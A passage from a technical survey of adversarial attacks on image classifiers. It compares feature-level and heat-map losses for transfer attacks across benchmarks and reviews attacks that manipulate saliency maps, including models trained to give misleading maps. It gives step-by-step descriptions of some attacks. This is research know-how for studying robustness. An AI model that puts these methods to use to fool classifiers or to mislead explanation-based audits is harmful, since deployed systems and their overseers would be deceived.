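| MEF | Seeks flat regions of the loss | 77.5 |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2 |

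The table doesn't compare attacks on equal terms, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between classes of attack can mislead. Many of the attacks with random transformations compute several gradients per step, and the success rates aren't adjusted for the extra computation. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, for instance by minimising BFA's loss on transformed images. The benchmark doesn't include such combinations, so it can't show whether adding BFA's loss would improve OPS.

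An attack can transfer strongly without replacing cross-entropy. BSR, for example, starts from the same idea as the heat-map losses. Its block shuffling is meant to make heat maps more consistent across networks, but its loss doesn't include the heat map.

Comparing MIG with SIM also comes close to a controlled test of a heat map. MIG replaces the ordinary gradient in the MI-FGSM loop with integrated gradients, while SIM averages the ordinary gradient over copies of the image with scaled pixel values. If the baseline is black, integrated gradients equal each pixel value times the average gradient over darkened copies, so the two attacks should take similar steps.

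Both average 47.9%, almost ten points above MI-FGSM, and they differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 victims. The gain evidently comes from averaging over copies, and multiplying by the pixel values to obtain a proper heat map adds nothing measurable. MIG uses the map as the step direction, not as a loss, so this result doesn't cover losses such as AoA's.

The adversarially trained victim model, on which the basic attacks barely differ, is also hard to fool with feature losses. FIA succeeds 41.1% of the time, P2FA 43.9% and BFA 44.6%. OPS, at 60.9%, is the only attack in the two tables above that exceeds 51% on this model.

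### Targeted transfer

The feature losses did much worse when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, BFA produced the target label 4.3% of the time on average, and only 24.8% on ResNet-50 itself. An attack that raises the target's logit averaged 14.8%, and L2T averaged 56.6%. Disrupting the features of the correct class does little to build up the features of another.

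FFT is a feature attack designed for targeted use. It starts from a finished adversarial image, strengthens middle-layer features that fit the target class, and weakens those of the original class. On ResNet-50, its success rate was 97.3%, compared with 57.2% for the logit attack. On the 12 other victim models, FFT averaged only 6.3% and the logit attack 11.2%.

The FFT result contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating the logits in targeted transfer. Their best evidence is CFM, which averaged 37.7%, but CFM randomly mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's computation, so little of its success comes from an importance-weighted loss.

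### TA-Bench and a stronger attack loop

The 2026 benchmark uses a single surrogate for most of its comparisons. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses ten, including convolutional networks, transformers and one network with neither convolutions nor attention. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, generates adversarial images on each network and tests them on the other nine. It uses 5,000 photographs that all ten networks classify correctly, and each attack runs for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

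Li and colleagues also asked whether a new loss still helps when the rest of the iterative attack is already strong. They searched combinations of random image transformations and types of momentum, using cross-entropy as the loss throughout. The best combination adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, randomly resizes, pads and shifts the image, and takes its steps with a variant of momentum. It processes only one transformed copy per step, so it needs about as many passes through the model as plain I-FGSM.

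They then ran the feature losses in both loops, after tuning the settings on 500 separate images. The table gives the victims' average accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | Plain loop, all ten surrogates | Plain loop, ResNet-50 | Stronger loop, all ten surrogates | Stronger loop, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.6 | 87.8 | 42.4 | 35.7 |
| FIA | 80.1 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 38.2 |
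| NAA | 72.7 | 70.3 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

In the plain loop, replacing cross-entropy with NAA lowers average accuracy by 19 points, and replacing it with FIA lowers it by more than 11. In the stronger loop, NAA has no advantage over cross-entropy, and FIA is nearly 12 points worse. Switching from the plain loop to the stronger one while keeping cross-entropy lowers accuracy by 49 points, far more than changing the loss does in the plain loop.

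The effects of the importance weights and the random image changes probably largely overlap, since both make the attack depend less on one exact version of the image. FIA's fixed weights may also limit an attack loop that uses a different version of the image at every step.

The averages hide large differences between surrogates. In the stronger loop, switching from cross-entropy to FIA barely changes accuracy with Inception-v3 as the surrogate (58.6% to 58.4%), but raises it from 53.0% to 76.9% with EfficientNetV2-M. NAA still helps on a few surrogates, lowering accuracy from 58.6% to 54.7% with Inception-v3 and from 46.6% to 41.3% with MLP-Mixer, the network without convolutions or attention.

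TAP and FIA rank in the opposite order on TA-Bench and the 2026 benchmark. On TA-Bench, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the plain loop, victim accuracy was 81.8% under TAP and 68.5% under FIA, whereas TAP did much better than FIA on the convolutional victims of the 2026 benchmark. The two benchmarks use different budgets, numbers of steps and victims, and the 2026 benchmark uses momentum by default. Evidently, a ranking of feature losses from one setting may not hold in another.

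One loss on weighted features, ILA++, kept a small advantage in the stronger loop, where it lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 41.5%. ILA++ uses the intermediate images of an ordinary attack to learn how changes in the features relate to the classification loss. Three of the four researchers behind TA-Bench also developed ILA++, but the benchmark used the same tuning procedure for every method.

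PNA, which keeps cross-entropy but ignores the gradient through the attention weights, performed better. Li and colleagues ran it on four surrogate transformers, and it left the victims with at most 31.5% accuracy on each. Cross-entropy with the full gradient left them with at least 32.7% on the same four. Changing how the gradient is propagated back through the surrogate therefore still helped where most of the feature losses did not.

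### Why the reported gains shrink

Part of the explanation is the choice of baseline. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have access to less information. When they gave one such baseline access to surrogate models, the paper's claim that its new attack outperformed the baseline no longer held. MI-FGSM has a different disadvantage against FIA and NAA, because it uses only one version of the image.

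Li and colleagues tested for this kind of handicap using three attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image, including TAIG, which uses integrated gradients as its direction. They gave a cross-entropy baseline the same image changes and number of backward passes as each attack. The baseline was stronger than the original attack in all three cases. Li and colleagues infer that the averaging, rather than the mechanism the inventors credited, may account for most of these attacks' strength.

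They did not build a matched baseline of this kind for FIA. With FIA's total computation, a ten-step cross-entropy attack could average gradients over two or three copies of the image at each step. In TA-Bench's 100-step runs, FIA's 30 preliminary gradients add at most about 30% to the computation, so this difference can explain little of FIA's gain in the plain loop.

Suya and colleagues would compare attacks by running time instead of by the number of steps, since a real attacker cares about the best result within a given time. Comparing at equal time would affect heat-map losses more than FIA, because ten steps on a gradient map take about as long as 20 cross-entropy steps. A cross-entropy attack could use the extra time for more steps, which don't always improve transfer, or for a second altered copy of the image.

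The results also depend on the networks used. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, FIA raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from MI-FGSM's 57.2% to 85.3%. In the 2026 benchmark, which used ResNet-50, FIA raised it only from 37.4% to 40.2%. Both tests used the same perturbation budget and number of steps. The surrogates have similar architectures, so the change of surrogate can't explain the whole difference. The trained weights, the image size and the layer under attack may account for the rest.

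Wang and colleagues point out that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights come from training with stronger image augmentation and are more robust, so results for the same architecture can depend on the year of the test. They also advise saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them. A 10-step attack with steps of 1.6/255 produces fractional pixel values, which the file format rounds by up to half a unit.

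In one comparison from the FIA experiments, a better baseline removes most of FIA's gain. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the cross-entropy attack PIDIM fooled VGG-16 91.2% of the time and FIA 91.5%. FIA's lead over PIDIM on the six other networks ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 points, well below its leads with images made on Inception-v3.

How images are prepared matters less. Real systems usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, which can weaken the perturbation. Li and colleagues note that the FIA and NAA papers only resized images to the victim's input size. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's full preparation, average accuracy on I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Skipping this step inflates the success rates of all attacks, but it is less clear that it inflates one loss's lead over another.

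## Conditions that make the gain over cross-entropy large or small

AoA fooled more images than PGD with cross-entropy in every transfer test that Chen and colleagues ran on ordinary networks. The gain ranged from 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the test networks.

### Surrogate and victim

Chen and colleagues made adversarial images on five networks and tested each set on seven others. AoA's gains over PGD, in percentage points, were:

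| Surrogate | DenseNet121 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | NASNet-Large | ResNet152 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 13.2 | 19.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 | – | 16.2 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| ResNet50 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 16.6 | – | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| DenseNet121 | – | 12.1 | 11.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| VGG19 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 4.1 | – | 9.1 |
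| Inception-v3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | – | 11.4 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 11.4 |

The smallest gain is from VGG19 to ResNet50, where PGD already succeeds 82.5% of the time and AoA 86.6%. The largest is from ResNet152 to Inception-ResNet-v2, where the success rate rises from 35.0% to 54.2%. A gain in points can't exceed PGD's failure rate, so it helps to divide one by the other. Averaged over the seven victims, in per cent or points:

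| Surrogate | PGD success rate | AoA's gain | Gain as a share of PGD's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | 44.1 | 12.9 | 23 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 21 |
| VGG19 | 72.1 | 8.0 | 29 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.2 | 7.8 | 11 |

VGG19 and Inception-v3 give almost the same gain as surrogates, but for different reasons. PGD fails to fool the target on few images when the surrogate is VGG19, and AoA succeeds on a larger share of those images than with any other surrogate. PGD fails on the most images with Inception-v3, but AoA succeeds on only about one in nine of them.

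That weakness is specific to AoA. FIA, which lowers importance-weighted features, gains more points from Inception-v3 than from any other surrogate that Wang, Guo and colleagues tested. These averages are calculated from their individual success rates:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, ordinary victims (%) | FIA's gain, ordinary victims | MI-FGSM, adversarially trained victims (%) | FIA's gain, adversarially trained victims |
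|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 15.9 | 27.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 27.1 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 22.8 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 11.6 | 59.8 | 23.5 |

FIA's gain over MI-FGSM shows the ceiling effect. On ordinary victims, the gain falls steadily as MI-FGSM gets stronger. On adversarially trained victims, where MI-FGSM leaves more room for improvement, the four gains are within five points of each other, and VGG-16's is twice as large as on ordinary victims.

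Choosing a better surrogate can matter more than changing the loss. On the six victims attacked from both ResNet50 and VGG19, switching from ResNet50 to VGG19 raises PGD's average success rate from 42.5% to 70.3%. Keeping ResNet50 and switching to AoA raises it by only 13 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG19's clearer heat maps might explain why adversarial images made on it transfer so well, but most of the benefit appears with PGD, which doesn't use heat maps.

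Testing a loss on a single victim can also be misleading. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the suppress and distract losses do about one point worse than PGD on DenseNet121, but 2 to 9 points better on each of the other six victims. The log-boundary loss without cross-entropy beats PGD on all seven, by 10.0 points on average, and adding cross-entropy increases that gain by another 3.2 points. The boundary loss does worse than PGD on all seven.

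### Input transformations for both losses

Cross-entropy attacks that vary the image are much stronger than plain PGD, so a fairer test gives both losses the same transformations. Chen and colleagues tried three combinations with ResNet50 as the surrogate. SI uses the scaled copies of SIM, DI the random resizing and padding of PIDIM, and MI momentum. TI approximates averaging over shifted copies. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over seven victims:

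| Added to both attacks | Cross-entropy (PGD) | AoA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| MI and DI | 50.9 | 56.6 | 5.7 |
| MI and TI | 52.1 | 64.9 | 12.8 |
| SI | 58.0 | 71.8 | 13.8 |

AoA keeps its full gain over cross-entropy with SI and with MI and TI together, but loses more than half of it with MI and DI together, a combination that helps PGD but not AoA. Momentum (MI) is probably not the cause, since AoA keeps its full gain when MI is combined with TI. Chen and colleagues used the settings recommended by the inventors of each transformation, who had tuned them for classification losses, so AoA might do better with a different amount of resizing in DI.

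PGD with SI does slightly better than AoA without SI. Adding scaled copies to plain PGD therefore helps about as much as switching to the AoA loss, and it requires no heat map or second differentiation. The two changes also work well together, adding nearly 28 points over plain PGD.

FIA's gain shrinks when both losses use PIDIM, the combination of patch-wise updates and random resizing. It drops from 37 to 21 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, from 27 to 15 with Inception-ResNet-v2, from 23 to 6 with ResNet-152 and from 12 to 6 with VGG-16. Much of this is again a ceiling effect, because cross-entropy fails less often with PIDIM and leaves less room for improvement. With Inception-v3, FIA's gain equals 59% of cross-entropy's failure rate without PIDIM and 54% with it. With ResNet-152, that percentage falls from 64% to 44%, so PIDIM already provides part of the benefit that FIA would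 otherwise add.

These transformations date from 2020 or earlier. FIA did worse than cross-entropy in TA-Bench's stronger attack loop, so its advantage under PIDIM doesn't carry over to every set of transformations. AoA's tests don't include a loop that strong.

### Defended victims

Chen and colleagues also put defences in front of the same seven victims, with SI added to both attacks. JPEG compression, pixel deflection and total variation minimisation all try to remove the perturbation before the network sees the image. Randomised smoothing classifies 100 noisy copies and combines the answers. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

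| Defence | PGD with SI | AoA with SI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 71.8 | 13.8 |
| JPEG compression | 48.1 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| Pixel deflection | 48.7 | 66.5 | 17.8 |
| Total variation minimisation | 51.9 | 67.8 | 16.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 45.0 | 48.5 | 3.6 |

The first three defences weaken PGD more than AoA, so the gain grows. This may be because AoA pushes images further past the victim's decision boundary, so they stay misclassified even after a defence removes part of the perturbation.

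Smoothing nearly removes the gain, but this is weak evidence about the losses because the added noise causes many errors by itself. The noise has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, roughly nine times the size of the perturbation. With smoothing, VGG19 misclassifies 90% of the images from either attack, compared with 70% and 80% without it.

Knowing that a victim was adversarially trained is not enough to predict whether a heat-map loss will help. In this experiment, adversarially trained victims gave both the largest and the smallest gain of the undefended comparisons. The success rate rose from 31.5% to 53.7% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 and from 26.1% to 44.0% on a similar Inception-ResNet-v2, but only from 18.2% to 18.7% on a ResNeXt-101 with extra blocks that denoise its feature maps. DAmageNet, made on VGG19, shows the same split. It raises the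 error rate of the adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 22.9% to 82.2%, but that of the ResNeXt-101 only from 32.2% to 35.4%.

When both losses are used with input transformations, FIA's gain on such victims depends on the surrogate, averaging 20.6 points with Inception-v3 and 0.2 points with Inception-ResNet-v2. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang, Guo and colleagues used different patch-wise update settings for the two attacks.

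### The layer under attack

The gain from a feature loss also depends on which layer it targets. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on a range of layers in Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that attacks on the middle layers transferred best. They argue that early layers do not yet represent the concepts that define a class, while late layers are too specific to the surrogate.

FIA's loss $\sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x')$, whose weights are gradients averaged over masked copies, suggests another reason. The two extreme choices of layer turn it into familiar attacks:

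- If the features are the logits themselves, the gradient is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others in every masked copy. Averaging changes nothing, and FIA becomes a plain logit attack. The same happens one layer earlier if the last layer is linear, because the gradients are then that layer's fixed weights.
- If the features are the pixels, the loss is $\sum_i w_i x'_i$ and its gradient is the same at every step. Ten steps then end where one large step would, as in FGSM, with an averaged gradient of the logit.

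There is therefore almost nothing to average at a late layer, or to recompute during the attack at an early one. On this reading, the layer with the most meaningful features isn't necessarily the best one.

The best layer also varies with the goal, since LAFEAT's white-box attacks usually worked best near the output.

Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each surrogate, then chose among them by measured success rate. A real attacker can't measure success on the victim, but could use other networks as substitutes. MI-FGSM has no layer to tune, so the search may slightly inflate FIA's lead.

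### Perturbation budget and number of steps

The main tests of AoA and FIA each use one perturbation budget and about ten steps, so they can't show how the gain over cross-entropy varies with either setting.

The percentage-point gain in attack success rate over cross-entropy must peak at an intermediate perturbation budget, because attacks using either loss fail with no budget and succeed with a large enough one.

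Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, varied the budget for an attack called NAMEA. It makes each image on four surrogates, keeps cross-entropy as its loss and uses Grad-CAM to choose which regions supply the gradient. The comparison below is with an attack that simply averages the surrogates' predictions. It gives average success rates on 17 victims, in per cent, with NAMEA's gain in brackets:

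| Budget | Averaging → NAMEA, momentum | Averaging → NAMEA, momentum and DI |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 42.6 → 60.8 (18.2) | 56.4 → 80.4 (24.0) |
| 12/255 | 55.8 → 76.9 (21.1) | 71.4 → 91.8 (20.4) |
| 16/255 | 64.6 → 85.8 (21.2) | 78.7 → 96.2 (17.5) |

As the budget doubles, the gain grows slightly with the weaker loop and shrinks with the stronger one, which already has few images left on which to improve. A heat-map loss would presumably behave similarly, but NAMEA is not a test of one. NAMEA outperforms simple averaging, but it takes 0.91 seconds per image instead of 0.03.

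FIA's gain over cross-entropy may grow with the number of steps, because its frozen weights could limit the overfitting that affects cross-entropy without momentum. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain was 19 points in TA-Bench, which used a plain loop of 100 steps, and less than 3 points in the 2026 benchmark, which used ten steps, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Whether networks share heat maps

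AoA is based on the premise that different networks produce similar heat maps. The evidence for this is a visual comparison, on three photographs, of heat maps from three networks, all of them convolutional.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Augmentation Method*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps from four convolutional networks and two transformers, and found that the maps differed considerably even when the networks predicted the same class. In a picture of a snake, for example, ResNet-18 relied on the belly and the Swin transformer on the head and tail. These maps are still similar at a coarser scale, since both highlight the snake. An attack that damages the whole object would therefore reach both regions, but one that concentrates on the surrogate's highest-scoring regions could miss those the victim model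 relies on.

Zou and colleagues tested the premise by covering the high-scoring area of ResNet-18's map with random noise in 1,000 images. As the covered area grew, accuracy fell by up to 30% on other convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. They conclude that the two families rely on different areas. Transformers may also be less affected by missing parts of an image. Covering random areas of the same size, or the areas that a transformer relies on, would help distinguish the two explanations.

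NAMEA uses the areas that a surrogate's heat map leaves out. Each step works as follows:

1. Take 16 small cross-entropy steps on a copy of the image, each on one of the four surrogates (two convolutional networks and two transformers), and keep the last gradient.
2. Do the same on a second copy, but before each step cover the current surrogate's high-scoring area with noise.
3. Add the first gradient to the part of the second that lies outside the high-scoring area, and move the actual image one step along the result.

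With momentum, NAMEA reached 58.7% on transformers and 63.2% on convolutional networks, compared with 48.4% and 54.3% for SMER, an ensemble attack with a similar running time. Removing the second gradient lowered the result by 9.2 points. When Zou and colleagues ran the second stage on the high-scoring areas or on random patches instead, both versions did clearly worse. This is good evidence that using the neglected areas improves transfer between model families more than just adding another altered copy would.

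Wang, He and colleagues (2023) noticed that adversarial images from earlier transformation attacks produced different heat maps on the surrogate and the victim. They then introduced BSR in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*. BSR needs only one surrogate. It cuts the image into four blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. This scatters the surrogate's heat map, so averaging the cross-entropy gradient over 20 such copies should favour changes that work regardless of which parts of the image a network relies on.

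BSR images made using Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 96.2% of the time and ResNet-101 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% and 63.5% for the attack that uses scaled copies. But BSR averaged over 20 copies per step, while the scaling attack used only five. Wang, He and colleagues also didn't measure whether the finished images produced more similar maps, so the result is stronger evidence that the transformation works than that their explanation for it is correct.

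### Why mismatched maps hurt targeted attacks most

In an untargeted attack on a picture of a snake, the snake is in the same place for every network, although their saliency maps may highlight different parts of it. A targeted attack has to create evidence for something that isn't in the picture, so there is no existing object to determine where a network will respond to that evidence.

In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used 200 adversarial images made on VGG16 with cross-entropy to compare the areas that VGG16 and each victim network scored highly for the target class. VGG16's area covered an average of 38% of the victim's area for ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and 25% for Inception-v3.

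Their remedy is to add features of the target class to many parts of the image at once. At each of 200 steps, the attack divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and makes a separate image from each by filling the rest of the image with the dataset's average colour. It then pushes these nine images and the full one towards the same target class. The method works with any classification loss and doesn't compute a heat map.

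Coverage rose to about 64% for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and to 50% for Inception-v3. The measure is biased towards this result, because a surrogate map with high scores all over the image covers more of any victim's map, even by chance. Zeng and colleagues didn't correct for the size of the high-scoring area.

The targeted success rates rose too. These are averages over four victims, in per cent, without and with the extra blocks. CFM is a stronger attack that mixes in features of other images:

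| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.1 → 36.8 | 38.6 → 49.7 | 60.9 → 69.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.7 → 30.5 | 24.2 → 38.5 | 51.6 → 61.4 |
| VGG16 | 0.2 → 10.2 | 7.7 → 15.2 | 17.7 → 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 → 6.0 | 2.1 → 8.4 | 12.7 → 26.8 |

Zeng and colleagues observe that weaker attacks improve more. This holds for ratios, but not for percentage points on Inception-v3, where CFM gains 14 points and cross-entropy gains less than 5. A very weak attack can leave so many images far from the target class that even a real improvement moves few of them into it. Gains in points can therefore be small when the success rate is near 0% as well as when it is near 100%.

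Using ten images per step also means computing ten times as many gradients. Success grew with the number of blocks and levelled off at about ten. Better coverage of the victim's map could explain this, but so could ordinary averaging over copies. A baseline with ten randomly transformed copies of the whole image would show how much the blocks themselves contribute.

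## Whether moving the heat map causes the misclassification

The search for heat maps that networks share assumes that moving the map causes the misclassification. On this view, the perturbation pulls the map off the object, so the classifier relies on irrelevant parts of the image and gets the label wrong. But the map might instead move as a by-product of whatever changed the label.

### Evidence from attacked images

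The causal claim draws on a 2018 analysis by Wu and colleagues. They found that heat maps from before and after the attack overlapped less when the attack changed the label (0.39) than when it didn't (0.57). They also compared the maps from before the attack with boxes drawn around the objects. In 5,857 images, the map overlapped the object by less than half. The attack fooled the classifier on 82.8% of these images, compared with 74.1% of all images. They suggest that the perturbation works by shifting and scattering the map, but call this only a possible explanation.

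*BlackboxBench* (2023) describes the same pattern in example images from transfer and query attacks. The heat map drifted from the object to trivial areas in successful attacks and stayed in place in failed ones.

These are correlations, because nobody controlled the map independently of the label. The classifier computes its logits from the same features that produce the map, so a perturbation that strongly disturbs those features will tend to change both.

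The change of label can also move the heat map by itself, because each Grad-CAM map is computed for one class and researchers often compute the map after the attack for the new label. *STROKE* compares maps this way and finds that they often shift, although its attack doesn't optimise a heat map. Wu and colleagues' formula for the map doesn't specify a class, so the overlaps they report may partly reflect this effect.

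Some successful attacks barely change the heat map. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after several attacks and found very high similarity for DeepFool, even though DeepFool has no term to preserve the map. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and attacks that push further past the boundary may disturb the map more.

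### Moving the map while the label stays

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked the heat maps of 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly. In up to 300 steps, they either lowered the scores of the most important pixels or moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third version of the attack raised the scores in a chosen region. In one photograph, it moved the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

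The maps changed drastically, while the network's confidence changed little. The labels stayed the same by design, since the algorithm returns only images that keep their label. The finding is that ordinary photographs can be altered this way within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Even random noise of that size left less than 30% overlap among the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, but it didn't substantially change the map's overall shape. Low pixel overlap therefore doesn't prove that the map has moved off the object.

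Dombrowski and colleagues, who imposed chosen maps on VGG-16 without changing any label, obtained comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and explained them geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient but leaves the output constant. If $h$ is the gradient map scaled to length 1, then for a smoothed network

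$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x', x),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its strongest curvature nearby.

Computing the heat map on a smoothed copy of the network largely restored the original map. One could therefore defend the causal claim by arguing that these attacks change only the local gradient and that the network still relies on the same parts of the image. But the same argument applies to an attacker's loss, which can move the map without changing what the network relies on.

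An attacker can disturb the map even without the network's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, used only a model's predictions and heat maps. Their attack works in one step:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability, and choose an image that the model confidently assigns to it.
2. Compute that image's heat map and select the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
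3. Blend those values faintly into the original image.

The table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a heat-map method that compares the image with several baselines. The attack blended in the top 10% of positive values at a weight of 0.06. Map change is the summed absolute difference as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%. Confidence change is in percentage points.

| Network | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, random noise |
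|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.8 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 109.3 | 56.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

On ViT-B/16, the attack changes the heat map about twice as much as noise does, and confidence hardly changes. On ResNet-18, the attack changes the map only slightly more than noise does, so noise alone would produce most of the change.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its X-Shift attack moves the heat map from the object to patches of background.

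### Models trained to give misleading maps

Developers can also change the heat maps with little effect on the labels by changing the network. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained a network to swap the maps of two classes, fire trucks and African elephants. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was spread across all the classes rather than concentrated in those two.

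In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained DenseNet models so that their heat maps always fell along the edge of the image. The models sorted iris images into seven types, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses. They averaged 97.7% accuracy over five runs, compared with 97.2% for models trained to focus on features that people had marked as important. A heat map that is always in the wrong place evidently need not cause misclassification.

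Piland and colleagues explain this by the difference between a logit and a decision. If training adds the same function $s(x)$ to every logit, the softmax cancels it and all the probabilities stay the same. But Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a single logit, which includes the gradient of $s$. If $s$ depends on the edge of the image, the heat map can move there.

Their remedy computes the map from the correct logit minus the mean of the others, so that $s$ drops out. They tested it by fine-tuning four ImageNet networks to give misleading maps and measuring the mean squared change in the maps:

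| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Mean-difference version | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

The new map is much steadier on three of the networks but not on ConvNeXt, so a shared shift in the logits can't be the whole explanation. Piland and colleagues don't report the ImageNet networks' accuracy after fine-tuning, so only the iris test supports their claim that a misleading map can be harmless.

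*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a more general reason. Real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. A theorem in the paper states that a function defined on such a part can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen derivatives in the directions leading away from it. Retraining can therefore change a gradient map at will without changing the output on any real image.

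### Changing the label while the map stays

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* tests the opposite case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed an attack called ADV² that aims for a wrong class $c$ and a chosen map $m^t$ together. Within a fixed budget, the attacker minimises

$$J(x', c) + \lambda\, \|m(x') - m^t\|^2 .$$

They used the clean image's own map as the target map $m^t$ to hide the attack. They tested 1,000 images on each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with four heat-map methods and a random target class for each image. ADV² succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 100% for PGD. The average overlap between the clean and attacked maps was above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for one.

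The search is more efficient if it starts with a few hundred steps of the ordinary attack and then adds the map term. The label has presumably changed by the time the map term is added, and moving the map back to the object doesn't restore the correct label.

ADV² can also combine a wrong label with an unrelated map. When the target map was a randomly placed patch, the attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded at least 99% of the time. With CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, the resulting maps differed on average by 0.04 from the random target and by 0.50 from the clean map. Plain gradient maps were harder to control, differing by 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the clean map.

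The weakness of these results is that an attack that preserves one kind of map doesn't preserve the others. The table gives the average distance between clean and attacked maps on ResNet-50, with a column for each map the attack preserved. Mask searches for the region whose removal most reduces the class's score, and RTS trains a separate network to predict the map.

| Map measured | None preserved (PGD) | Gradient preserved | CAM preserved | Mask preserved | RTS preserved |
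|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Mask | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

An attack that preserves the gradient map moves the CAM map slightly more than PGD does, so ADV² could be hiding the shift in only one method's map while what the network relies on still changes. But preserving the CAM map reduces the movement of the Mask and RTS maps by more than a third, so the methods have something in common. If a single map is a poor guide to what the network relies on, then using a loss on a single map to change that reliance is an equally poor approach.

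### How much of the map has to change

Complete heat maps, such as integrated gradients, can't stay exactly the same when the output changes. With a fixed baseline, their signed sum changes by exactly as much as the output $F$, so

$$\|m(x') - m(x)\|_1 \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_i \big(m_i(x') - m_i(x)\big)\Big| = |F(x') - F(x)| .$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound, using the clean image as the baseline. It limits how well an attacker can preserve such a map, but it doesn't determine where the map has to change. If a class's probability falls by 0.9 and the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel's score falls by less than 0.00002, so the highest scores can stay on the object.

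*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu et al., 2020) makes the strongest case for a link between map and label. It shows that, when map change is measured properly, an attack can hardly alter the label without altering the map, and confirms this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained only to keep their maps stable under attack also developed robust labels, and they handled large perturbations better than networks trained with leading forms of adversarial training.

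This intervenes on the map, which Wu and colleagues' analysis does not do. But if the measure of map change is complete in the sense above, the output can't change more than the map does, so training that keeps the map from changing also keeps the output from changing. The result would then show that the map contains the output, which is true of any complete map, and not that moving the map off the object causes the error.

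### Heat maps as a search direction

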